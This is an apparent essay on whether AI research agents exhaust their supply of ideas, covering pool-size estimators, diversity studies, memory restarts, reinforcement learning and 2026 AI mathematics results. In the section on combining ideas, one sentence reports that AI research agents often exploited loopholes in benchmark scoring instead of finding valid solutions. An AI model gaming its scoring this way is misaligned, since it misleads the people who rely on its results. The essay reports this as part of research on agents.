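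## Do AI systems run out of ideas when nothing new comes in?

More chips help only if the AI systems doing the research still have ideas worth testing. If a model's training has ended, it gets the same instructions and background papers every time, and it is never told how its ideas turned out, then each request is a draw from a fixed set of probabilities. Some ideas come up often and others rarely, and the odds are the same on the millionth draw as on the first. The model could in principle produce any text, so its pool of ideas has no sharp boundary, but in practice the pool is limited to ideas likely enough to turn up in a search of realistic length.

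In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research, such as how to make a model's answers more factual. Only about 200 ideas per topic, or 5 percent, were not near-copies of an earlier one. The share of new ideas kept falling from batch to batch, and the running total of distinct ideas levelled off, even though each prompt listed the titles of all earlier ideas, asked the model to avoid them, and included ten papers chosen at random each time.

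In a blind comparison, 79 researchers rated the top AI ideas about 0.9 points more novel, on a ten-point scale, than ideas from 49 experts. A model can thus produce ideas that seem original individually but still produce few distinct ones. Much stronger models have since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the figure of 200 distinct ideas is mainly of historical interest, but the method for counting them still works for any model.

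### Estimating a pool from its repeats

Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, compared the search for ideas to catching fish in a lake and throwing each one back. The fewer fish there are, the sooner the same ones turn up again. If a pool holds T equally likely ideas, n draws find on average about

u = T·(1 − e^(−n/T))

different ones. Kornish and Ulrich applied this to 1,368 product and business ideas from five groups of students. Repeats were rare, and the estimated pools ranged from about 1,000 ideas for the narrowest assignment to more than 2,000 for the broader ones. For 200 different ideas in 4,000 draws, the formula gives a pool of 200, and the first 1,000 draws would already have found all but one or two of them.

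Real pools contain common and rare ideas. The common ones cause most of the repeats, so a formula that assumes all ideas are equally likely underestimates the pool's size. Two other estimates rely on the rare ideas instead. Let f1 be the number of ideas that have come up exactly once, and f2 the number that have come up exactly twice.

The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next idea is new:

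chance of a new idea ≈ f1/n

Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the mathematician who later described the self-improvement loop, developed this estimate while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. It works because the last idea on the list was new when it arrived only if it appears nowhere else on the list. Since the draws come in random order, any of them is equally likely to be last, so the chance that the last idea was new is the share of draws whose idea appears only once. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a formal version and calls the quantity being estimated the missing mass.

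A second formula estimates how many ideas are still unseen. The statistician Anne Chao published it in 1984, and *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) cites it among the standard work on the problem:

unseen ideas ≈ f1²/(2·f2)

Suppose each rare idea appears m times on average in a list of this length. Its chances of appearing zero times, once or twice are in the ratio 1 to m to m²/2. If N ideas have not appeared, the number seen once (f1) is about N·m and the number seen twice (f2) is about N·m²/2, so m cancels out of the formula and leaves N. When some ideas are rarer than others, the true number of unseen ideas is higher than the formula's result, which is therefore a minimum.

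Suppose a model produces 500 ideas, 150 of them distinct. Of these 150, 40 came up once (f1 = 40) and 20 came up twice (f2 = 20). The chance that the next idea is new is 40/500, or 8 percent. The number of unseen ideas is at least 40²/(2·20), or 40, so the pool holds at least 190. If those 40 are equally rare, the next 500 ideas will include about 25 of them, the 500 after that about 9, and another 500 about 3.

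Many rare ideas may therefore remain even after a long run of repeats. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applied such estimators to language models asked to list mathematical theorems and human diseases. The models' output typically covered only 20 to 50 percent of their estimated knowledge, and rare theorems might not appear even after hundreds of requests.

### What counts as the same idea

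All these formulas require a rule for when two ideas are the same. Si and colleagues used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, which defines a direction in space. They measured the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if the texts have nothing in common. They counted ideas with a similarity above 0.8 as duplicates, a cut-off they chose after looking at examples.

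A higher cut-off makes more ideas count as different, which increases both the number found and the estimated number unseen. This table extends the invented example to three cut-offs for the same 500 ideas:

| Cut-off | Different ideas found | f1 | f2 | Chance that the next idea is new | Estimated pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 310 | 200 | 50 | 40% | 710 |
| 0.8 | 150 | 40 | 20 | 8% | 190 |
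| 0.7 | 50 | 6 | 6 | 1.2% | 53 |

The model's output is the same in every row, but someone using only the bottom row would conclude that the model was finished, while someone using only the top row would keep it running.

Another problem is that Si and colleagues compared each idea with all earlier ones, including those already marked as duplicates. If the second idea resembles the first, and the third resembles the second but not the first, the third counts as a duplicate. It would have counted as new if they had compared it only with the ideas they kept. Their rule therefore can't give a higher count of new ideas than the alternative, and may give a much lower one.

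The size of the estimated pool also depends on the task. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) had a language model invent products and found that 13.8 percent of its ideas were repeats, which implies a pool of about 3,700 ideas. That is more than Kornish and Ulrich estimated for their students, although the two studies judged similarity differently. A prompt that made the model first list short titles and then revise them to be bolder produced more varied ideas, but the advantage faded after 750 to 800 ideas, when the model began to run out of new ideas for that prompt. Each estimate therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, prompt, task and similarity cut-off.

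### How the ideas of newer models compare with human ones

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, collected 219,655 AI-generated ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. They combined five language models with five ways of organising the work, which ranged from a single request to a tournament between competing hypotheses. Each run started from five published papers. All the prompts asked for novelty, and all but the simplest set-up could search for more papers. Distance in this table is 1 minus the similarity described above:

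| Measure | Human papers | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between two ideas in the same area | 0.599 | 0.554 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.410 | 0.322 |
| Share of the field's most common keywords of the following year that the ideas covered | 36.5% | 28.5% |

The human papers in the last two rows are later papers that cite at least one of the starting papers. Authors sometimes cite a paper in passing, so some of this later work may be about something else, which would exaggerate the human distance. The comparison in the first row is also uneven, because the human papers come from many teams with different training and equipment. But even ideas from two different models were on average 0.570 apart, less than two human papers in the same area. AI ideas were more concentrated in all of the 12 fields except mathematics.

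Asking agents for bolder ideas moved the ideas further from the starting papers but not from each other. The set-up that told its agents to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before" produced the ideas that were furthest from the starting papers, at 0.382, but also closest together, at 0.541. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found something similar with product ideas. An agent that repeatedly revised its ideas to make them bolder had an average distance of 0.575, compared with 0.739 when a person chose the problem and AI proposed the solution. People working without AI produced the most varied ideas, but the model's ideas became significantly more varied when the prompts gave it different personas and set constraints on what the product had to do.

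Models also propose connecting or combining existing work more often than human researchers do. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers. They gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine language models and asked for a new idea. Between 47 and 64 percent of the models' ideas were motivated by a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12 percent of the human ideas. Between 23 and 39 percent of the models' ideas used combining or unifying existing approaches as their main method, compared with 5 percent of the human ideas.

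Chen, Zhao and Cohan sorted the motivations into seven categories and measured how evenly the humans and the models used them. By their figures, the humans' spread was equivalent to using about 6 categories equally often, and the models' to using between 3 and 4.4. The prompt may explain part of this difference. It included several papers and an instruction to look for gaps across them, which the human authors did not have and which encourages ideas that connect the papers.

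Ideas become somewhat more varied when a model reasons longer before answering. *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification* generated over 300,000 ideas with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at low, medium and high levels of reasoning effort. Going from low to high increased the average distance between ideas on the same keyword by 13 to 36 percent. AI judges' ratings of the ideas' originality, feasibility and clarity did not detectably change. A prompting method called Verbalized Sampling, in which a model lists several possible answers with their probabilities, did at least as well at low effort, with 80 to 100 percent less reasoning text per idea. Much of the narrowness therefore seems to come from how people prompt the models. It is still unknown whether the extra distance makes any scientific difference.

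Average distance measures how spread out ideas are, not how many there are. A model that cycled forever through five unrelated ideas would have an average distance of about 0.8, well above that of the human papers, even though it had only five ideas. The newer studies therefore support the claim that models search a narrower area than people do, but they don't show how soon a current model would run out of ideas.

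### What results from experiments add

When a model is shown the results of its earlier ideas, its odds of producing any given idea are no longer fixed, because each result changes its input for the next request. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns ideas into code, runs the code and reports the scores. They gave it two tasks: improving the method for training a small model to solve maths problems, and training a small language model quickly in a version of the public contest.

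In each round of their evolutionary search, a model proposed 50 or 80 ideas. Some were variants of earlier successes, and others had to be completely new. Within ten rounds, the best results were far ahead of the starting point:

| Problem | Starting point | Best result of the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on maths problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

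The human result for maths comes from students on a Stanford course, and the one for training time comes from the contest's leaderboard in December 2025. On the training-time problem, GPT-5 did much better when it was given the results of earlier rounds than when it generated the same number of ideas, up to 240, without them.

But two of the three models soon levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 69.4 percent in round 2, after it found that a simpler training rule worked better and tuned the settings around it. GPT-5 also levelled off early. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving with more rounds, and it found its best training recipe in round 9.

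On the maths problem, the plateau could be a true ceiling, since the best student reached almost the same level. On training time it can't be, because people had reached 2.1 minutes. Some of the remaining improvements may have been beyond the models' reach, but Opus found some that GPT-5 and Sonnet missed under the same rules, which suggests that those two stalled while there were still improvements they could have found. The search design may have contributed, since Si and colleagues reduced the share of completely new ideas from round to round. *EvoGens* (2026), which generates research ideas by combining and mutating earlier ones, also gained less after its third round, and the paper attributes this more to the method and the budget than to a shortage of ideas.

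In other experiments, agents settled on research directions too early. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) followed six models through 100 rounds of research on one task. Most of them increasingly returned to directions they had already explored. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the same set of variables, while Kimi K3 introduced new sets until the end. Exploring new sets of variables was more strongly associated with good results than any other measure in the study. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents with hundreds of hours of GPU time committed to unpromising approaches too quickly, even though the researchers required a minimum exploration time.

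Zhong, Li and colleagues (*Automating ML for Science*, 2026) tested whether a stalled agent can improve without a better underlying model. They gave agents 12 hours and eight GPUs to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks, such as predicting the flow of power through an electricity grid. At least one agent beat the published result on every benchmark, mostly with routine engineering. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the results by an average of 10.4 percent. But the agents narrowed their search over time. An agent that found a helpful component in the first hour would often spend the rest of the run fine-tuning around it.

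Zhong and colleagues then added three short instruction documents. One told the agent to act as a "crazy research scientist" who looks down on fine-tuning, one covered how to manage experiments, and one made the agent ask itself every hour whether it was still trying anything creative. The average improvement rose to 20.1 percent. On the power-grid benchmark, the reduction in error rose from 64 to 91 percent after the agent built the physical laws of circuits into the training. The same model could evidently produce better ideas than it had been using. However, the instructions also told the agent to read the literature, so part of the gain may have come from new information.

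A search can also stall because of how it chooses between ideas. In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), people and AI spent a month improving a model of how cells behave. The range of ideas widened, from 10 new families of changes in an early group of 15 runs to 37 in the next 14. Yet every change that survived extended the existing best version, because each alternative had only a few attempts to beat a month of tuning. Counting ideas alone would not have revealed this problem. The study recommends giving new directions protected time for tuning before comparing them with the current best.

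### Why training on reward narrows the pool

Si and colleagues also tried to train an open model, Qwen3-30B, to be a better researcher through reinforcement learning. The model proposed a batch of ideas, the system scored them, and training made ideas that beat the batch's average more likely. On the maths problem, the average score rose from 25 to 34 percent in 40 rounds, but the best score in each round went up and down without a trend. On the training-time problem, the model increasingly proposed two simple changes, which were swapping a standard component for a similar one and averaging recent versions of the model. These made up 51 of the first 128 ideas, and 119 of 128 by round 68.

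This kind of training rewards a high average, while research depends on the best idea. Suppose a safe idea always scores 50, and a bold idea scores 80 one time in ten and otherwise fails and scores 0. The bold ideas average only 8, so training makes them rarer. If their share falls from 20 percent to 2 percent, a batch of 128 changes as follows:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
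| Share of bold ideas | 20% | 2% |
| Average score | 41.6 | 49.2 |
| Chance that at least one idea scores 80 | 92% | 23% |
| Expected best score | 78 | 57 |

In the experiment, ideas that failed to run scored zero. Ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, probably because they were more complicated. The model's reasoning soon became much shorter, and the model could raise its average score just by proposing ideas that were easy to program.

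Training also favors common ideas over equally good rare ones. If two ideas score the same, but one appears 50 times in a batch and the other once, training reinforces the first 50 times and the second once. An idea with a probability of one in a thousand is missing from 88 percent of batches of 128, and the model learns nothing about it from those batches. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues more generally that, without outside exploration, this training mostly changes the probabilities of answers the model already produces.

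The same effect appears when models solve problems with checkable answers. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success on a single try by 2.1 percentage points, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 tries fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. That drop may be a single problem, since the percentages would fit 20 and 19 problems out of 30. The broader evidence is stronger, since *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* cites earlier work that found such losses across several training methods, model families and kinds of task.

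The narrowing depends on what the training rewards. In the table above, a rule that rewarded the best score in each batch would favour the mix with more bold ideas. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes methods of this kind, which train a model on the best of several attempts. These methods preserve more variety, increase the number of problems solved at least once, and let learning continue on hard problems where ordinary training stalls. The remedy is less certain for research ideas. Si and colleagues tried penalising similar ideas, rewarding length and showing the model its earlier attempts, but they saw no clear gains in the first rounds and stopped those runs early.

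### Whether repetition matters

This repetition may not matter much. If 95 percent of a model's output repeats the rest, a company looking for good ideas can filter out the copies and lose only some computing power. Kornish and Ulrich found that ideas similar to many others tended to be more valuable than isolated ones. People may converge on an idea because it is good, in which case missing the more unusual ideas is no great loss.

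How much a smaller pool of ideas matters depends on how their quality varies. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 4,000 different ideas is on average 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 200 is 2.7 above. Losing 95 percent of the pool therefore reduces the best idea's lead over the average idea by only about a quarter. But if a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, so that an idea ten times as valuable is ten times as rare, the best of 4,000 is typically worth 20 times as much as the best of 200. Tuning a program's settings is probably closer to the first case, and searching for a new way to build AI is probably closer to the second.

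The most direct evidence that variety helps comes from *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* by Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), who analysed 11,000 runs by agents based on six language models, on 75 machine-learning competitions. For each run, they counted how many kinds of model the agent planned to train in its first five ideas. Agents with more varied ideas won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. The stronger language models also had more varied ideas, so the correlation could simply reflect ability.

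To test whether varied ideas cause better results, Audran-Reiss and colleagues told two types of agent, both running on the same language model, to propose similar ideas. The share of attempts that won a medal fell from 45.5 to 38.6 percent for one type and from 47.0 to 38.6 percent for the other. About half of the drop came from two competitions in which the agents kept trying to use the same model and ran out of time. Agents with more varied ideas made the same mistake but also tried something else. Much of the benefit of variety therefore came from having another approach when the agent couldn't get one working, and agents that program better would need this less.

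Later evidence is less favourable to variety. *FML-bench* (2025) found that among agents using the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. *FML-bench* (2026), a larger comparison of six agents on 18 research tasks, found no significant association between the variety of solutions and the final result, though early progress and a focused direction did matter. Always building on the current best solution tended to work better when improvements were plentiful, while searching more broadly tended to work better when they were scarce.

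A small pool of ideas can also yield many combinations. For example, 200 ideas can form 19,900 pairs and 1.3 million groups of three. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 of the best solutions by AI research agents and judged only three to be novel. The others mostly combined known techniques, and agents that departed from standard methods more often exploited a loophole in the scoring than found a valid new approach. So agents can make a lot of progress without new ideas. But techniques often overlap, and two changes that fix the same weakness help little more than one alone.

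The objection is strongest for a single project, which can succeed with one good idea, whereas a self-improving loop needs another after each success. If a pool contains ten compatible improvements that each make software 5 percent more efficient, together they make it 63 percent more efficient, and any further improvement has to come from outside the pool. A narrow search might find those ten faster than a broad one, as the results in *FML-bench* suggest for cases where improvements are plentiful. Tests that last 12 or 24 hours mostly measure that early stage, so they are weak evidence about whether the same agents would still be finding improvements after a year.

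## What refills the supply of ideas?

A pool of ideas empties only if researchers use up ideas faster than new ones come in. As an illustration, suppose a field starts with 1,000 ideas to find, and each idea that researchers find makes ρ (rho) further ideas possible on average. After A finds, the number of open ideas is

1,000 + ρA − A

The pool empties when A = 1,000/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, it yields 2,000 ideas in all, and with ρ = 0.9 it yields 10,000. If ρ is 1 or more, the pool never empties. Epidemics follow the same arithmetic and die out if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average.

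The refill also affects how long the pool lasts. The last column of this table assumes that a team of fixed size finds ideas at a yearly rate of 20 percent of the open ones:

| ρ | Ideas found in all | Number of open ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | halves every 3.5 years |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | halves every 7 years |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | halves every 35 years |
| 1 | no limit | stays at 1,000 |
| 1.1 | no limit | doubles every 35 years |

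After five years, a field with ρ = 0.9 has 905 open ideas and a field with ρ = 1.1 has 1,105. Researchers would hardly notice the difference, although only the field at 0.9 has a ceiling. Even with ρ above 1, progress could slow if the new ideas are smaller or harder to find than the old ones.

Nobody has measured ρ for AI research, but there is evidence on several things that could get a stalled search producing ideas again, from erasing the chat history to a breakthrough that changes a whole field.

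### Combining old ideas

New ideas often come from old ones. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) compares research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to breed better ones. If ideas combine in pairs, ρ rises by itself as ideas accumulate. Suppose one pair in 10,000 yields a useful idea. The 1,001st idea can pair with 1,000 earlier ones, so it leads to 0.1 new ideas on average. The 10,001st leads to one on average, and after that each find adds more ideas to the pool than it removes.

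The number of possible combinations of ideas soon becomes so large that finding candidates no longer limits growth. According to *Recombinant Growth*, the ultimate limit is our ability to "process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form". In automated research, that limit would be the chips and time needed to test ideas.

Charles Jones, the economist behind the Jones equation, takes up the argument in *Recipes and Economic Growth*. He cites the observation that a children's chemistry set allows more combinations than there are atoms in the universe. He then adds Weitzman's combinations to a search model by the economist Samuel Kortum, in which researchers draw ideas of varying quality at random.

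A huge number of combinations can bring only modest progress. With n ingredients that can each be included or left out, there are 2^n − 1 possible recipes. If recipes become 2.7 times as rare with every extra point of quality, the best of N recipes scores about ln(N) + 0.58 on average. Ten ingredients give 1,023 recipes, and the best scores 7.5. Twenty ingredients give about a thousand times as many recipes, but the best scores 14.4, which is less than double. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes but adds only 0.69 points to the best score, so exponential progress requires exponential growth in the number of ingredients.

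The supply of ingredients is also decisive in a simulation by Basnet and Magee (2016). *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* tries to explain why 28 technologies improved exponentially, at rates between 3 and 65 percent a year. In each step, every idea is used on average in one attempt to combine it with another, and a quarter of the attempts produce a new idea. Each attempt uses two ideas, so the stock grows by 12.5 percent per step.

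If ideas can combine without restriction, this growth never ends, but the simulation then counts repeated mixes of the same two ideas as new inventions. Basnet and Magee therefore let each invention use a basic idea only once. A basic idea is one that first puts a natural effect to use, such as sending light through a glass fibre that reflects it inwards. With this rule, the stock of ideas cannot exceed 31 with 5 basic ideas, 1,023 with 10, or about a million with 20. The stock grows exponentially at first and then levels off, forming an S-curve.

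In the full version, science supplies a new basic idea whenever scientific understanding has grown by a set factor. Here is the average growth of the stock per step:

| Basic ideas at the start | New one per 1.5-fold growth in understanding | New one per 3-fold growth | New one per 5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 6% | 4% |
| 10 | 13% | 12% | 12% |
| 20 | 12% | 12% | 13% |

Each new basic idea doubles the limit, and a stock that grows by 12.5 percent per step doubles in about six steps. One new basic idea every six steps is therefore roughly enough to sustain exponential growth. In the two slow runs, the stock repeatedly reached the limit, stopped growing until the next basic idea arrived, and then grew again.

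The run with 10 basic ideas and the slowest inflow grew smoothly for a long time before it began to stall. A stock that starts with 20 basic ideas would need more than 90 steps to reach its limit even if no new ones arrived. So a long period of smooth exponential growth is poor evidence that the inflow is enough to sustain it.

Basnet and Magee chose these values to explore the model, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how fast basic ideas really arrive. But it shows that the same rule for combining ideas can produce an S-curve or steady exponential growth, depending only on the inflow of basic ideas. Garrett (2012), in *Modes of growth in dynamic systems*, finds a physical parallel in raindrops, whose growth slows as they take up vapour but can accelerate once they start absorbing other droplets. An AI system that only rearranged what it had learned in training would resemble the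 version with a fixed set of basic ideas. Experiments could supply new ones, but in the simulation science stalls unless technology keeps providing better instruments.

### Clearing an agent's memory

When an AI agent stops making progress, erasing its memory sometimes helps. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents four automatically scored tasks, such as speeding up a program for a simulated chip and improving the training of a small language model. All the agents ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

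On one task, a programming contest problem, the researchers waited until progress had nearly stopped and then compared two ways to continue. Some agents made 30 more attempts in the same session. Others made 30 more attempts after a restart that erased their conversation and every earlier solution except the best one.

| Set-up | Gain from continuing | Gain after a restart | Cost of continuing | Cost after a restart |
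|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% | $6.66 | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% | $27.51 | $13.97 |
| Four agents that could see each other's solutions | 1.4% | 9.2% | $24.67 | $15.32 |

Restarting was cheaper because the model no longer had to process a long history at every turn. The sizes of the gains are uncertain because there were only three repetitions on a single task. For the team that shared solutions, the gain after a restart had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points. But restarting did better on average in all three setups.

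From their records, the agents seem to have stopped looking before they ran out of ideas. On the chip task, agents working alone spent two thirds of their budget on turns that produced no new solution. In all but one of these 532 turns, the agent read at most one file, changed nothing and declared a plateau. One agent, whose program took 1,710 clock cycles, wrote that it had "reached the practical limit of this machine configuration". It later got down to 1,644, and a team with restarts reached 1,077. Another agent worked out a new design but rejected it because of a mistaken estimate. It later corrected the estimate but still didn't test the design, because the change seemed too complex and risky.

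Agents also made smaller changes as their sessions grew longer. In the first ten attempts after the plateau on the contest problem, the median change was 40 lines of code for restarted agents and 6 lines for those that continued. One restarted agent on the chip task tried a new way of reading data that at first slowed the program from 1,201 cycles to 1,409. It then borrowed a trick from another agent and cut the count to 1,136. An agent that made only small, safe changes would not have got past the slower version.

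But restarts gave diminishing returns. On the contest problem, the team's average score rose by 11.2 percent after the first restart, 4.8 percent after the second and 1.7 percent after the third. If every further restart gained 0.4 times as much as the one before, together they would add only about 1 percent. The other tasks showed a similar but less regular decline. Tan and colleagues expected this, because most of the tasks have a best possible score. The scores alone can't show whether the agents were approaching the best possible score or the best their model could find.

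*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) ran eight identical agents on one task, and their final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100. If the agents had leveled off because there were no ideas left to find, their scores should have been about the same. The agents with low scores must have missed improvements that the same model was able to find. To see where each agent had searched, the researchers had a language model judge which solutions took similar approaches, then used its judgments to map the solutions. Each agent's solutions mostly stayed in one region of the map, which the paper calls an "idea basin".

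Cai and colleagues' remedy combines restarts with competition. After a third of the budget, and again after two thirds, four copies of the agent start with the current files but an empty chat. Each works for a short time, and the best one carries on. They tested this on 13 tasks, from packing shapes to locating the source of groundwater pollution, with some runs lasting more than four days. On a scale from 0 to 1, the method averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for a single agent with the same budget and 0.54 for the best of four independent agents that split the budget. The method had the best average on every task except a code-breaking problem, where a single uninterrupted agent did better.

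The researchers also separated the two parts of the method on 11 of the tasks:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One agent throughout | 0.45 |
| Clearing the chat only | 0.55 |
| Competing copies only | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.71 |

Starting with an empty chat helps, but it doesn't guarantee a new approach. In one run on the shape-packing task, three of the four fresh copies stayed where the old agent had been searching. The fourth moved about ten times as far across the map in one step as any single agent had after the first quarter of its budget. It won the competition, and the run finished with 93.9 points, compared with a median of 84.6 for single agents.

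Restarts should help most on problems at the edge of a model's ability. Cai and colleagues gave three smaller models logic puzzles of varying size. A model's repeated runs on a puzzle ended with nearly the same score if the puzzle was easy or far too hard for it, and differed most when the model did about half as well as a specialised program. A new attempt at a problem far beyond a model's ability is therefore unlikely to do better than the last.

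A restart uses the same model with the same knowledge, so it can recover overlooked ideas but does little to expand the range of ideas the model can generate. In the experiments of Si and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have plateaued early because they missed ideas that a restart could have recovered. A plateau that persists through several restarts is much better evidence that a model has run out of ideas.

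### New papers and more freedom

The next step up is to give the agent something it didn't have before. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that spent about ten weeks designing an image-recognition network. The network had to use an unusual design, so the agent couldn't simply copy a well-known one. It ran about a hundred experiments, one at a time, and kept a change only if accuracy improved.

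During the first 42 experiments, the agent had no access to research papers and mostly adjusted settings. The researchers then let it search papers and published code. They also gave it explicit permission to change the program itself and told it to base its proposals on earlier research. These are the results on the first set of test images:

| Experiments | Stage | Success rate | Average gain per success |
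|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Early discoveries | 67% | 5.71 points |
| 7–13 | Tuning | 71% | 0.32 points |
| 14–42 | Plateau | 21% | 0.17 points |
| 43–67 | After the new access and instructions | 38% | 0.19 points |

The best design of the first stage came from experiment 30, and the 12 experiments between it and the change did not improve on it. After the change, accuracy rose from 95.10 to 96.59 percent, which removed almost a third of the errors. The share of experiments that changed the program's code, not just its settings, rose from 5 to 76 percent.

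Safdar and Saadeldin call the range of actions open to the agent the most important influence on its productivity, but their figures support a more modest claim. The 29 experiments in the plateau added about 1 point of accuracy in total, and the next 25 added 1.5, so progress per experiment was about 1.7 times as fast. The first change, which added a standard component to the network, gained 21 points, far more than either period.

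It is also unclear which of the changes helped, because the agent got papers, freedom to edit the code and new instructions all at once. The researchers ran the project only once, without a comparison agent that kept the old rules. The agent might have done as well if they had just told it to stop adjusting settings. The papers may have helped less than they seem to have, because the agent kept returning to famous ones that it probably knew from training.

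Access to papers did not prevent later plateaus. In the final stage, on a much larger collection of images, only 2 of 18 experiments succeeded, for a combined gain of 0.26 points. After the second success, the agent proposed five variations on the same component, and all of them failed. Its notes at the time included the advice to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another small variation. The rule of keeping only immediate improvements encouraged small variations, because under it the agent could not develop a new approach that started out worse.

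A new problem can also make failed ideas useful. One training technique, which blends pairs of images, lowered accuracy by 0.68 points when the agent was sorting images into 10 categories, but raised it by 0.77 points with a larger network and 100 categories. Label smoothing, which makes a model less certain of its answers during training, also went from harmful to helpful. An automated research programme that permanently discards failed ideas would lose this source of ideas. In this case, the agent retested its old settings only after people told it to.

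### Stronger models

A more capable model can find ideas that its predecessor could not find in any number of restarts. Mathematics is the clearest recent example, since the problems stay the same while the models change. In January 2026, Terence Tao estimated that AI tools could solve only one to two percent of open problems with minimal human help, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. That same month, the mathematician Daniel Litt put AI's ability at about the level of a contest problem, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*.

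The results at the time were consistent with these judgements. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a test of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system slightly improved the best known solution on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight.

Within months, AI was solving much harder problems:

- In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine (2026) called it the first historically significant proof by an AI model.
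- By August, OpenAI's unreleased Astra model had solved ten major open problems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who said that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not yet solved a Millennium Prize problem.
- Soon afterwards, 10,000 AI agents directed by mathematicians at OpenAI solved one of those too. As Kakaes, in *Transformation*, reports, they found that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down at a singularity.

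Specialists confirmed that the August problems were of a different kind. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist who had spent years of his doctoral work on one of them, wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that the earlier solutions to Erdős problems were "cool", but he felt the importance of the new ones "in my bones". In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson was most excited by a result about the number of steps needed to compute the permanent, a basic quantity in the theory of computation.

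An estimate of what AI can reach may therefore be badly out of date within half a year. But the Navier–Stokes result could owe as much to the number of agents and to the mathematicians directing them as to a stronger model. If a single agent has one chance in 10,000 of finding a certain proof, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent agents finds it is 63 percent. To separate these causes, someone would have to give an older model the same problem, budget and guidance.

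The distinction matters for the shape of growth because, in the apple-picking model, more copies of one AI model only use up the ideas within its reach sooner. Agents take off only if their successes extend the reach of the next generation. The proofs show that the reach of AI can grow quickly, but not how much of that growth came from research done by AI.

A stronger model can also use up a field's open problems faster than people pose new ones. Tao warned in September that AI is mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" and that they could become scarce (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can trigger a huge AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians then have a reason to keep promising directions to themselves, which would reduce the flow of new problems.

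Other mathematicians doubt that the stock of problems is fixed. Lauren Williams of Harvard, speaking to The Washington Post (2026), called it a misconception that mathematicians just pull conjectures out of a box and try to prove them. They also decide which questions are worth asking, and a proof can suggest new ones. Human mathematicians substantially improved the AI result on Erdős's distance problem within weeks. Tao fears that the ρ in the sum at the start is below 1 for mathematics at the present speed, and Williams's point is a reason to think it could be higher. AI systems could raise ρ by posing good problems themselves, but we can't tell from the proofs of 2026 whether they can, because people had posed the famous problems long before.

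### Whole fields

Across a whole field, a breakthrough can open many new lines of work at once. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, tried to measure this in 7.18 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025. They treated every noun in a title or abstract as an idea and followed it over time:

- An idea counts as **stable** in a year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next.
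- It is **new** in the first year in which it is stable.
- It is **dead** once it has not been stable for three years in a row, though it can come back.
- The **active** ideas are all those that have ever been stable, minus the dead ones.

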